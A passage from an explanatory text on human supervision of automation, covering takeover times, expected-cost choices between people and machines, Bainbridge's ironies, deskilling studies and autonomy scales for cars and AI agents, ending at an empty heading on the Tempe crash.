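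The waiting time also depends on how many other robots there are, so it isn't a fixed property of the robot. Suppose the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around 90 and 30 seconds. Standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 8 seconds with two robots, 18 with three and 31 with four, even if the operator notices every request immediately. Using the wait measured with two robots in the formula would give a fan-out of 3.4, which is too high. The same queue can form when one person reviews the work of several coding agents.

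Fan-out is most useful as a quick check on an ambitious staffing plan. If the formula gives 3 and the plan needs 12, the plan won't work as it stands. But a result of 3 doesn't establish that three machines are safe, because the formula ignores the consequences of leaving one waiting. A survey robot that stops on the seabed for 31 seconds loses only time, but an aircraft heading for a hill could crash in that time.

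### Displays that help with prediction

A predictor display, such as the stick-figure arm drawn over a delayed television picture, can help a supervisor compare readings with a prediction. When Noyes and Sheridan tested this kind of overlay at MIT in the 1980s, operators finished simple handling tasks faster than with the delayed picture alone.

Such a display helps the operator see earlier when the likely result differs from the plan. But like a rehearsal in simulation, it is only as accurate as its model. If an aircraft's autopilot and display use the same wrong wind forecast, their outputs can match even though both are wrong, so the crew should also have a measurement that doesn't depend on the forecast.

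Another approach is to show the supervisor the automation's commands as well as their results. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, tried conveying the commands through touch, using a haptic display. They expected this to help because a command comes before its effect. In their simulation, an observer who could use the command as well as the output estimated the controller's goal with about 30 per cent less error.

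They then tested ten people aged 20 to 26. Each participant watched three coloured targets and a cursor on a screen, and pressed a key to show which target the cursor was following. A human operator, standing in for automation, moved the cursor with a joystick and occasionally switched targets. In the haptic condition, a bar connected this joystick to a second one under the participant's hand, so the participant could feel the commands. In the visual condition, the participant could see the second joystick move but didn't touch it. In the third condition, the second joystick stayed still.

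| Condition | Time with correct target selected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling the commands | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |
| Seeing the commands | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
| Neither | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |

Gilbert and colleagues report only one statistically significant difference between two conditions, which was in accuracy between feeling the commands and seeing them. They don't report that feeling the commands was significantly better than having no extra information, which is what a designer would most want to know. Some participants said they ignored the moving joystick in the visual condition or found it distracting, which fits the idea that a person already watching a screen has little use for something else to watch.

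The comparison also had two problems. The participants practised with the haptic display and with no display, but not with the visual one, so practice might explain part of the difference. The human operator also followed the targets less accurately when the bar connected the joysticks, probably because the bar added weight. This made the participants' job harder in both conditions with extra information, so the haptic display may be somewhat better than it appeared in the results. Gilbert and colleagues plan to replace the operator with a motor, which would remove the second problem.

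Each trial lasted only 90 seconds, and the participants had nothing else to do. People in Parasuraman's second experiment, who also had no other tasks, detected failures very well without any special display. A more useful test would keep people busy with other tasks for an hour while they monitor automation that hardly ever fails. The haptic display might do better there, because a person can feel a joystick move while looking at something else. But people stop noticing a steady sensation, such as the pressure of a watch strap, and they might stop noticing the joystick too.

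## Intervening, and learning from the result

An intervention starts when the supervisor notices a fault. The supervisor then has to find the cause, choose a response and carry it out, and usually has to give control back to the machine.

### The steps of an intervention

Suppose an automatic controller keeps a chemical reactor at 80 degrees by opening and closing a cooling-water valve. One afternoon the temperature reaches 84, and the operator intervenes in five steps:

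1. She detects the fault when she sees that the temperature is still rising with the valve wide open.
2. She diagnoses it. A faulty thermometer, a stopped pump or a blocked filter could all explain the reading. A second thermometer also shows 84, and the pump is running but the flow is half of normal, so she suspects the filter.
3. She decides between stopping the reaction, which would ruin the batch, and sending the water through a spare pipe.
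4. She acts by opening the spare pipe and setting the cooling valve by hand.
5. Once a colleague has cleaned the filter, she hands the valve back to the controller.

In 1976, Curry and Gai divided the response to a failure into detection, identification and corrective action, according to a review by MITRE, an American research organisation. An operator whose mental model doesn't match the system can make an error at any of these stages. If this operator believed that the pump always stops when the filter blocks, she would see the pump running and wrongly rule out a blocked filter.

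The last step is easy to forget because the emergency is over. Many controllers add up past errors to remove a small, persistent one. If this controller kept adding during twenty minutes of manual control, it might call for far too much cooling as soon as it regained control of the valve. Engineers prevent this by making the controller track the valve's actual position while a person is setting it. The operator also has to restore any set point she changed during the fault, or the reactor will run at the wrong temperature all night.

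### How long drivers take to respond

Researchers studying these responses in cars usually measure takeover time from the request to take over, or from the event that makes it necessary, to the driver's first steering, braking or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times from these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers about 82 metres in 2.72 seconds.

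Much of the range in takeover times comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one experiment, participants had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest experiment, participants had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds. They probably could have responded much sooner but had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a driver's ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare may sensibly check the mirrors and adjust the seat first.

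They also compared conditions within the same studies:

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| A visual task with the hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| A request by sound instead of vision alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

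The comparison between sound and vision rests on at most five studies. The effect of a second takeover matters for interpreting the rest of the research, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. A driver responding to a first takeover request may be slower than these averages suggest. The averages also leave out some participants who didn't respond at all.

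Only five of the studies used real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four car manufacturers reported. Those cases probably came from test vehicles with trained drivers who were watching for trouble, whereas many simulator participants were reading or using a phone, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that simulators make people slow.

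What matters for safety is how takeover time compares with the time available. Liang and colleagues call the difference the takeover buffer:

$$\text{takeover buffer} = \text{time budget} - \text{takeover time}$$

With seven seconds' warning, a driver who takes control in 2.7 seconds has 4.3 left to complete the manoeuvre, while one who needs eight seconds is a second late. Even an average driver can run out of time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes road tests in which two cars issued the takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane, so anyone who waited for the request would probably be out of the lane before touching the wheel.

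Liang and colleagues cite evidence that when the budget is very long, drivers can mistake the early request for a false alarm, because nothing looks wrong yet, and may then ignore it.

### Fast responses and good recoveries

Drivers tend to take over faster in dangerous situations, so a short takeover time is not a sign of safety. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in less urgent ones.

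A quick response can also be the wrong one. Experimenters often measure response time up to the moment when the steering wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10 per cent. A driver who swerves into the next lane without looking can therefore record a shorter time than one who checks the mirror and then steers round the obstacle. Several studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a lot to think about.

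A driver who takes over from automation may act before diagnosing the problem. In a simulator experiment, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better situation awareness, or grasp of what was happening around them, reacted sooner, particularly in their reflexive responses. But situation awareness was not the strongest influence on the quality of the takeover. A warning that gets drivers' hands to the wheel sooner may therefore do little to improve their actions afterward.

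Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied how the gap between cars changes during real takeovers. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver has to keep watching the road. They examined 6,206 of these in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle, excluding planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights.

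Drivers began braking or steering before the system disengaged in 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved either action. Wang and Zhou therefore timed events from the moment of disengagement, and their figures are not comparable with takeover times measured from a request. They measured time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing. Among 2,031 takeovers where the gap was closing at disengagement, 78.5 per cent had a lower minimum time to collision in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

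The danger can grow after the driver has taken over, even if the driver responds well. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of three seconds. If the closing speed doesn't change for the first 1.2 seconds, the gap shrinks to 18 metres and the time to collision to 1.8 seconds.

This also means the 78.5 per cent figure doesn't show that the drivers made things worse. The gap was already closing, and nobody knows what the automation would have done if they had not intervened. The recordings came from cars fitted with openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system, and volunteers contributed some of them, so these drivers may be more interested in the technology than most. The study is still good evidence that a safety assessment shouldn't end when the person takes control. The smallest gap and the hardest braking over the next few seconds are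 better measures of the recovery than the time of the driver's first movement.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

A designer who doubts that a person will respond well can let the machine respond by itself. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to compare the two by their expected cost. The comparison has to count two kinds of error: a miss, which is a failure that gets no response, and a false alarm, which is a response when nothing has failed. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of each decision is

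$$E = p\,m\,C_m + (1-p)\,f\,C_f$$

where $p$ is the probability of a failure, $m$ is the share of failures missed, $f$ is the share of normal cases that produce a false alarm, and $C_m$ and $C_f$ are the costs of the two errors.

Take a machine tool that has a fault on 1 per cent of its runs. A miss costs 1,000 because the tool breaks, and a false alarm costs 10 because production stops for a few minutes. A person misses 10 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal runs. An automatic monitor misses only 2 per cent but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent. Then

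$$E_{\text{person}} = 0.01 \times 0.1 \times 1000 + 0.99 \times 0.01 \times 10 \approx 1.10$$

$$E_{\text{machine}} = 0.01 \times 0.02 \times 1000 + 0.99 \times 0.05 \times 10 \approx 0.70$$

The machine is the better choice. If a false alarm costs 30 instead, the person's expected cost rises to 1.30 and the machine's to 1.69, so the person is the better choice. The choice reverses at a false-alarm cost of about 20, even though their ability to detect faults is unchanged.

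The better choice also depends on how likely a fault is. With false alarms back at 10, the person is the better choice if fewer than about one run in 200 has a fault, because the machine's false alarms then outweigh the few faults there are to miss. A manufacturer who makes the tool more reliable may therefore have a reason to give the decision to the person instead of the machine.

Sheridan and Parasuraman note that the method can also compare different modes of automation. For example, the factory could stop the tool if either the person or the monitor detects a fault, or only if both do. If their errors are independent, the expected costs are:

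| Who can stop the tool | False alarm costs 10 | False alarm costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| The machine alone | 0.70 | 1.69 |
| Either one | 0.61 | 1.79 |
| Only both together | 1.18 | 1.19 |

Letting either one stop the tool works best when false alarms do little harm. When false alarms do a lot of harm, it is better to require both to agree. A rule such as "a human must always approve" therefore suits some systems but is harmful in others.

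This analysis is weak because it assumes that the person's error rates stay the same. Only about one in six of the monitor's alarms is real here, so a person who has to confirm them may start dismissing them without looking. A person who acts as a backup may also stop checking, since the monitor catches 98 per cent of faults. If this raises the person's miss rate from 10 to 50 per cent, the expected cost of letting either the person or the monitor stop the tool rises from 0.61 to 0.69. The monitor alone has an expected cost of 0.70, so adding the person reduces it by only 0.01, before counting the person's wages.

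Under expected cost, one loss of 1,000 also counts the same as a hundred losses of 10. This is reasonable for broken tools but much less so where a miss could kill someone. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria.

### Bainbridge's ironies

A person's miss rate depends partly on practice, and automation gives people less of it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate, including taking over when the automation fails. These are the hardest parts of the job, so the operator needs to be unusually skilled. But people keep their skills by using them, and the machine now does most of the work.

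If a plant has five operators and 500 disturbances a year, each operator handles about 100 of them without automation. If a controller handles 99 per cent of the disturbances, five a year are left, or one for each operator. That one is also likely to be unusual, because the controller handles the ordinary ones.

Operators also lose track of the present situation. An operator who takes over suddenly has to work out what the process has been doing for the last hour while the fault gets worse. Someone who had been running it by hand would already know. People who have been watching automation instead of doing the task are slower to detect a problem and to respond correctly, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. It develops faster than loss of skill and can be corrected faster. A very skilled pilot can be out of the loop after an hour of looking at something else and recover after a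 minute with the instruments, whereas skill is lost over months or years and can't be restored that quickly.

Another irony is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator who monitors it probably can't judge whether those decisions are right. The operator may be able to spot an absurd result, but not one that is slightly wrong.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually spent years running it by hand, so the plant may be "riding on the skills" they gained then. Their successors won't have that experience. A company could therefore automate a plant, see excellent results for fifteen years, and discover the problem only when the older operators retire.

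### Replies from training and design

The usual answer is to train operators on a simulator, where they can practise a rare failure every month. Hawley and colleagues recommend regular sessions for tasks that operators no longer do routinely. But they also point out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, and that even when designers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system would behave. Simulators are therefore best for failures that are rare but well understood, such as an engine fire. They are less useful for the strange failures that automation tends to leave to people, although practice at diagnosing unfamiliar simulated faults may help.

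Better training can also reduce the out-of-the-loop problem. Hawley and colleagues conclude from Ericsson and Charness's research on expert performance that highly skilled people need less continuous involvement to keep track of a situation, and that they recover their understanding faster after an interruption. This makes Bainbridge's argument somewhat less bleak, but operators still have to acquire that skill.

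Designers can leave the operator with enough real work to stay involved. The tasks have to make sense together, since an operator left with a few unrelated tasks will struggle to form a mental model of the whole process. Asking a bored operator to keep a written log is a poor substitute because people can copy numbers without thinking about them. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people did better when the division of tasks between them and the automation changed over time than when it stayed fixed. One practical way to vary the division is to have the operator run part of the process by hand for an hour each week, when a mistake would do little harm.

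This lowers the plant's performance every week in return for a better recovery once a year, because people are slower and less accurate than the controller at many tasks. Managers can easily see the weekly loss but may never see the benefit.

Another approach is to make rapid intervention unnecessary. If an automatic train detects a fault it can't handle, it can stop and wait ten minutes for a person to diagnose the problem, which removes most of the time pressure. This works well where the machine can reach a safe state by itself, but an aircraft has to keep flying until a person or an automatic system lands it.

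Some loss of skill may also be acceptable if the automation is reliable enough. Suppose manual flying leads to one accident in 50,000 flights, while an automatic system fails once in 10,000 flights and leaves the pilots to recover. If well-practised pilots recover 99 per cent of the time, there is one accident in a million flights. If out-of-practice pilots recover only 90 per cent of the time, there is one in 100,000. That is half the accident rate of manual flying, but ten times the rate with well-practised pilots. Bainbridge's argument is therefore a stronger reason to give pilots practice than to avoid automation.

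### The Patriot air-defence system

The American Patriot system shows how poorly prepared a supervisor can be for a rare but crucial decision. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. In semi-automatic mode the operators make more of the engagement decisions, and in automatic mode the computer makes them while the operators monitor it. Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in automatic mode in both Gulf wars. These missiles approach so fast that a person could hardly do the whole job by hand.

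Patriot units also fired on friendly aircraft. In 2003 they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Hawley and colleagues attribute such engagements to the system misclassifying the objects it was tracking. It had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar.

The right intervention would have been to hold fire, but that required an operator to doubt the computer's classification, look for other evidence and decide very quickly that it was wrong. The military Boards of Inquiry concluded that training had contributed to the incidents, and criticised an emphasis on "rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Crews had learned to give a fixed response to each indication on the display.

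A drill of this kind makes the operator almost another automatic component. In the machine-tool example, requiring the person and the monitor to agree prevented nearly all false alarms because their errors were independent. But an operator who applies a rule to the computer's classification will repeat the computer's errors, so having a human in the loop adds no independent check.

Hawley and colleagues divide what crews need to know into facts and rules, judgement about what to do in a given situation, and the ability to do it using buttons and keys. They found that classroom teaching covered the facts and simulator sessions covered how to use the controls, but judgement got little attention. They recommend realistic scenarios, reviews after each exercise and enough time to develop expertise. These recommendations fit the errors well, but Hawley and colleagues report no experiment showing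 that crews trained this way make fewer of them.

The case also differs slightly from the usual skill loss, because many of the crews had probably never learned the judgement they needed. The problem is closer to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators, and refresher training wouldn't fix it.

### What people forget, and what they never learn

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested which skills airline pilots retain. Sixteen pilots flew routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could mostly still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding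 which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

This supports only part of Bainbridge's argument, since the physical skills had lasted better than one might expect. It also suggests that a pilot who disconnects the autopilot on a clear day but leaves the map on is practising the wrong skills. The pilots' performance on the mental tasks was related to how often their thoughts wandered while the automation was flying. Pilots may therefore be able to keep some of these skills by supervising attentively, though a correlation among sixteen people is weak evidence. Casner and colleagues tested the pilots at only one point in their careers, so the study can't show how good each of them used to be.

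More recently, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

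If the AI caused this drop, it did so surprisingly fast. Three months seems too short for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like, so the doctors may instead have searched less thoroughly because they were used to the computer pointing things out. The study compared different patients before and after, so something else may have changed at the same time. The result is a good reason to run a randomised trial, and to keep measuring doctors' unaided performance wherever such a system is in use.

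In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, and those without it scored 67 per cent. The experiment measured learning over a very short period, so it doesn't show what happens over a career. But people who supervise AI-written code have to recognise its errors, and the developers with the assistant had learned less of what they would need to do that.

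### Learning from logs, debriefings and incidents

Practice is only useful if the supervisor finds out what worked, which can be hard after an intervention. An operator who shuts down a pump because of a strange noise will see that nothing bad happened, but she can't tell whether she prevented an accident or stopped a healthy pump. If she shuts it down every time she hears the noise, she will never find out, and her belief that the noise is dangerous will seem better supported each year.

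A log can help because it records what happened before the intervention as well as after. In the reactor example, the log shows that the cooling valve had been opening a little wider every day for three weeks to keep the temperature at 80 degrees. The operator can learn several different things from this:

- Her plan should include cleaning the filter every two weeks, before the flow falls too far.
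- Her instructions to the computer should include an alarm for a valve that is more than 80 per cent open, even if the temperature is normal.
- Her mental model should include the fact that a widening valve at a steady temperature can mean a blocked filter.

The first two changes deal with this fault, while the third may also help her understand a different one, such as a worn pump that delivers less water. A team that only adds an alarm after each incident can end up with hundreds of alarms and little understanding of the plant.

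The log doesn't show why the operator waited six minutes before opening the spare pipe. She may not have noticed the temperature, or she may have noticed at once and spent the time checking the thermometer. The two explanations call for different remedies, so somebody has to ask her which is right. This is the main purpose of a debriefing, and it is best done before she has heard what everyone else thinks.

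Software can do part of the work. Hawley and colleagues describe OSCAR, an American air force program that used the record of a simulated air battle to compare each of the pilot's manoeuvres with the tactics manual. This gives quick and detailed feedback, which is particularly useful for beginners still learning the rules. But a human instructor would be needed to recognise when a pilot had a good reason to depart from the manual. Used alone, such a program could encourage the rote behaviour that the Boards of Inquiry criticised in the Patriot crews.

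Incident reports let people learn from events they haven't experienced. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, an operator who works 1,800 hours a year will meet it about once every five and a half years. Two hundred operators who share their reports will have about 36 cases a year to learn from. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006), written for NASA, applied the same approach to human-automation failures. The French warning about the A320's two descent modes was also meant to teach crews who had never made the error.

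Collections of incidents, however, are biased toward cases where people failed to correct the automation, and include few where they corrected it and carried on. They also rarely include the number of uneventful hours, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Fifty reports of pilots who mistrusted a correct warning show how the mistake happens, which may be enough to redesign the display, but they don't show that pilots should always trust warnings.

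### When the machine changes itself

All this learning loses some of its value if the machine adapts, as the household thermostat did, or receives frequent software updates.

Sheridan and Hennessy touch on this problem in a diagram of what the person and the computer each know about a system. If the computer uses a capability the person doesn't know about, without explaining it, the person will think it is an error. Suppose an adaptive controller learns that it can cool the reactor more cheaply by starting ten minutes early. The operator sees the valve open while the temperature is normal, assumes a fault and closes it, skilfully overriding a controller that was working correctly.

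The opposite error is at least as dangerous. After a few such surprises, she may assume that odd behaviour means the controller is working correctly in a way she didn't expect, and fail to intervene when the valve does stick open.

After the machine changes, the supervisor needs to relearn only what normal operation looks like, where the machine fails, and whether her usual interventions still work. For example, a new version might reopen the valve a minute after she closes it. Knowing its average performance is less useful, because a version that makes half as many errors can be harder to supervise if the remaining errors are a kind she has never seen.

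Her evidence about reliability also goes out of date when the machine changes. A machine that fails on 2 per cent of tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 150 in a row, so she needs about 150 faultless tasks before she can be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 2 per cent. If the machine does 50 tasks a week and changes every week, no version will complete 150. She can use results from earlier versions, but only if she has some reason to think they still apply after the changes.

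One solution is to let the machine change only at set times, and to test each new version on the old logs before using it. The operator can then review the cases where the old and new versions would have acted differently, which is much quicker than waiting for those cases to happen again. The test becomes less reliable after the first difference, because a different action would have changed what followed, so she needs a simulator to test longer sequences.

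Changing the machine less often also prevents it and its supervisor from learning from the same error at the same time. For example, a bedroom might be two degrees too cold every morning. The owner turns the thermostat up two degrees, and that night the thermostat, which has been adapting to the household, also adds two degrees to its morning target. The next day the room is two degrees too warm. If they both correct this as well, it will be too cold again. They could avoid the problem if the thermostat displayed its planned change, or if either waited a few days before correcting again.

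## Five functions compared with a single autonomy label

A software update can substantially change a supervisor's work without changing the machine's autonomy label. A "Level 2" car is usually still Level 2 after an update, even if it now makes mistakes at roundabouts instead of motorway exits. Sheridan's five functions describe the supervisor's work more fully than a label does, but they are harder to use. Some people who use labels have good reasons for wanting a single word or number.

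### A scale for one decision

Sheridan is partly responsible for the labels. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their arms, and listed ten ways for a person and a computer to divide a decision. Slightly simplified, they are:

| Level | The computer's part |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has decided |
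| 2 | Helps to work out the options |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
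| 9 | Does the whole job and determines whether to report |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale for a single step in a task. A ship's computer might hold the course at level 7 while it suggests routes at level 3, so the ship as a whole has no single level. Later writers often applied the scale to complete systems anyway.

The scale also measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 6 differ mainly in who chooses the action, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in the computer's reporting. No level describes a computer that waits for approval, acts, and then never reports whether the action worked. Such a computer would leave its supervisor with plenty of authority but very little to monitor.

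### Driving levels

The best-known labels today come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The 2021 edition of its standard J3016 has six levels:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system can't continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
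| 3 | System | System | Driver, on request |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System | System | System |

A system at Levels 1 to 4 works only in certain conditions, such as on motorways or within one city, while a Level 5 system can drive wherever a human driver reasonably could.

These labels are more informative than they look, because each number stands for the answers to several questions. The answers change in a fixed order, so anyone who knows the standard can work them all out from the number. At Level 3, for example, a driver may stop watching the road but has to respond to a request to take over.

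The fixed order of levels works partly because the standard excludes some kinds of automation. Automatic emergency braking monitors the road and acts on what it detects, but only for a moment, so SAE doesn't count it as sustained driving automation. A car with excellent emergency braking and a car with none can both be Level 0, even though the driver of the first is much more likely to survive a lapse of attention.

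SAE's levels also describe what the manufacturer intends the feature to do, and no test can establish the level conclusively. A prototype intended for Level 4 is still classified as Level 4 on a public road, even when an employee behind the wheel has to watch everything it does. The label is badly misleading about the employee's job, even though it classifies the product correctly.

### Loops, and levels for AI agents

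Two other common labels don't use numbers. With a "human in the loop", the system usually waits for a person to decide or approve. With a "human on the loop", it acts by itself while a person watches. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) notes that the second phrase usually means the person could intervene but doesn't have to. The two phrases correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on the 1978 scale. Neither phrase specifies how much time the person has to decide, which could be ten seconds or ten hours.

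Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a scale for software that uses AI models to take actions, such as searching the web or running code. They define autonomy as the extent to which the designer meant the agent to work without its user, and they name each level after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
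| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and expertise while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and removes obstacles |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

Naming the levels after the person is an improvement because it makes the designer state the person's role. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from ability. They imagine an agent with the same model and tools given the same request at different levels: a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At Level 2, the user keeps the data analysis and lets the agent read the literature. At Level 4, the agent does both and asks her to confirm the report's format. So a designer can give a very capable agent a low autonomy level by making it consult the user before each step.

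Their proposed test doesn't fully maintain this separation. The evaluator first runs the agent without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, $T$, it counts as Level 5. If not, the user gets a little more involved each round until the agent reaches $T$. Suppose an agent succeeds on 72 per cent of tasks alone, 85 per cent with approvals, and 93 per cent with advice. It is Level 5 if $T$ is 70 per cent, Level 4 if $T$ is 80 per cent, and Level 3 if $T$ is 90 per cent, even though its design is the same in all three cases. The test measures how much help an agent needs to reach a given standard, which is useful to know but not quite the same as how much involvement the designer intended.

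Level numbers don't correspond from one scale to another either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a consultant at Level 2, contributing only when a person invokes it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, at Level 3. Another scale in the compendium defines its lower levels by the number of tasks automated, from one to a range, but its top level by the absence of oversight, so it isn't clear where to put a machine that does one task unsupervised.

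### Rating four functions separately

Sheridan later helped to write a less compressed scheme. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, rate automation separately for four functions:

- information acquisition, such as pointing a sensor or recording a measurement;
- information analysis, such as predicting where an aircraft will be in five minutes;
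- decision selection, or choosing what to do;
- action implementation, or doing it.

Each function can have its own level of automation, from low to high. A weather radar that draws a storm's likely path is high on the first two functions and low on the others, because the pilot decides whether to fly around the storm and carries out that decision. An airbag is high on all four. The 1978 scale mostly covered the third function, so the later model includes it as part of a larger framework.

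Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers choose what to automate. The designer proposes a level of automation for each function, considers the likely effects on the person's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and revises the proposal. After that, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious an error would be. The approach treats automation as changing the person's work as well as replacing part of it.

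The model comes closer to Sheridan's five functions than a single label does, but its four functions cover only one pass through a task, from sensing to acting. Its ratings give the machine's share of each function. They don't show who set the goal, who wrote the instructions, or whether anyone learns from the results. Two robot arms could have identical ratings on all four functions even if one needs an hour of teaching for each new part and the other needs a week.

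### The argument against a single rank

The case for the five functions rests on a simple argument:

1. The amount of planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning that a person does can vary separately. A better command language reduces teaching, for example, without necessarily reducing monitoring.
2. A single rank has only one value, so it can't record variations that go in different directions.
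3. Therefore two systems with the same rank can require very different work from their supervisors.

A single autonomy rank can lose much of the detail about who does what. For a rough count, suppose that each of the five functions is done by the person, by the computer, or by both together. That gives $3^5 = 243$ possible profiles. One system is clearly more automated than another only if the computer does at least as much in every function and more in at least one.

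For any one function, there are nine combinations of states for systems A and B, and in six of them B is at least as automated as A. Across all five functions, there are $6^5 = 7{,}776$ combinations in which B is at least as automated as A on every function. Removing the 243 cases in which A and B are identical leaves 7,533 pairs that can be ranked without weighting the functions, or 26 per cent of the $243 \times 242 / 2 = 29{,}403$ possible pairs. To rank the other pairs, somebody has to decide how much monitoring is worth an hour of planning. The pipeline robot's supervisor had the same difficulty when she compared time with pipe inspected, and there is no reason to expect one set of weights to suit everyone.

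The count weights all profiles equally, but some are more common than others because designers tend to automate certain functions together. If they always automated functions in the same order, a rank would lose no information, much as SAE's numbers lose little about the duties in its table. The argument proves that a rank can hide large differences, but whether it usually does is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by industry.

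### Two systems at level 6

Two invented systems are both at level 6 on the 1978 scale because the computer acts unless a person stops it. One waters a farm. Every evening it sends the farmer a watering plan for the night and starts it at midnight unless she cancels it. The other helps a ship avoid collisions. When another vessel comes too close, it proposes a turn and carries it out after 20 seconds unless the officer on watch objects.

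| Function | Farmer | Ship's officer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chooses crops and a water budget once a season | Plans a route before each voyage |
| Teaching | Enters soil types and limits when the crops change | Enters the route and a minimum passing distance |
| Monitoring | Reads one message each evening | Keeps watch throughout the shift |
| Intervening | Has about five hours to press "cancel" | Has 20 seconds, and may have to steer by hand |
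| Learning | Compares the watering with the harvest | Reviews each close encounter after the watch |

If each night's message takes five minutes to read, the farmer spends 12.5 hours on monitoring over a 150-night season. A ship at sea for 250 days a year needs 6,000 hours of watchkeeping. Both jobs are level 6, but no one could hire or train people for them from that label alone.

Most of the difference in the example comes from the time available and the consequences of a mistake. Nobody claimed that the level included either, so someone who prefers levels could fairly object that the example is biased. The five functions don't automatically include them either. The table is informative because I filled it with times and tasks, and a row with only "monitoring: yes" for both people would have been no better than the label. The list of functions does prompt an analyst to ask about five kinds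 of work, which makes a missing answer easier to notice.

Systems with different autonomy labels can also involve similar work. If a clerk has to approve each payment that a computer proposes, and 400 arrive in an hour, she has nine seconds for each and soon approves them all. This is level 5, but it works much like level 6, except that she still has to approve each payment. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about two agents, one that can earn money by itself and one that needs a single approval to do so. If the user readily gives the approval, the two agents carry similar risks.

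### The Tempe crash

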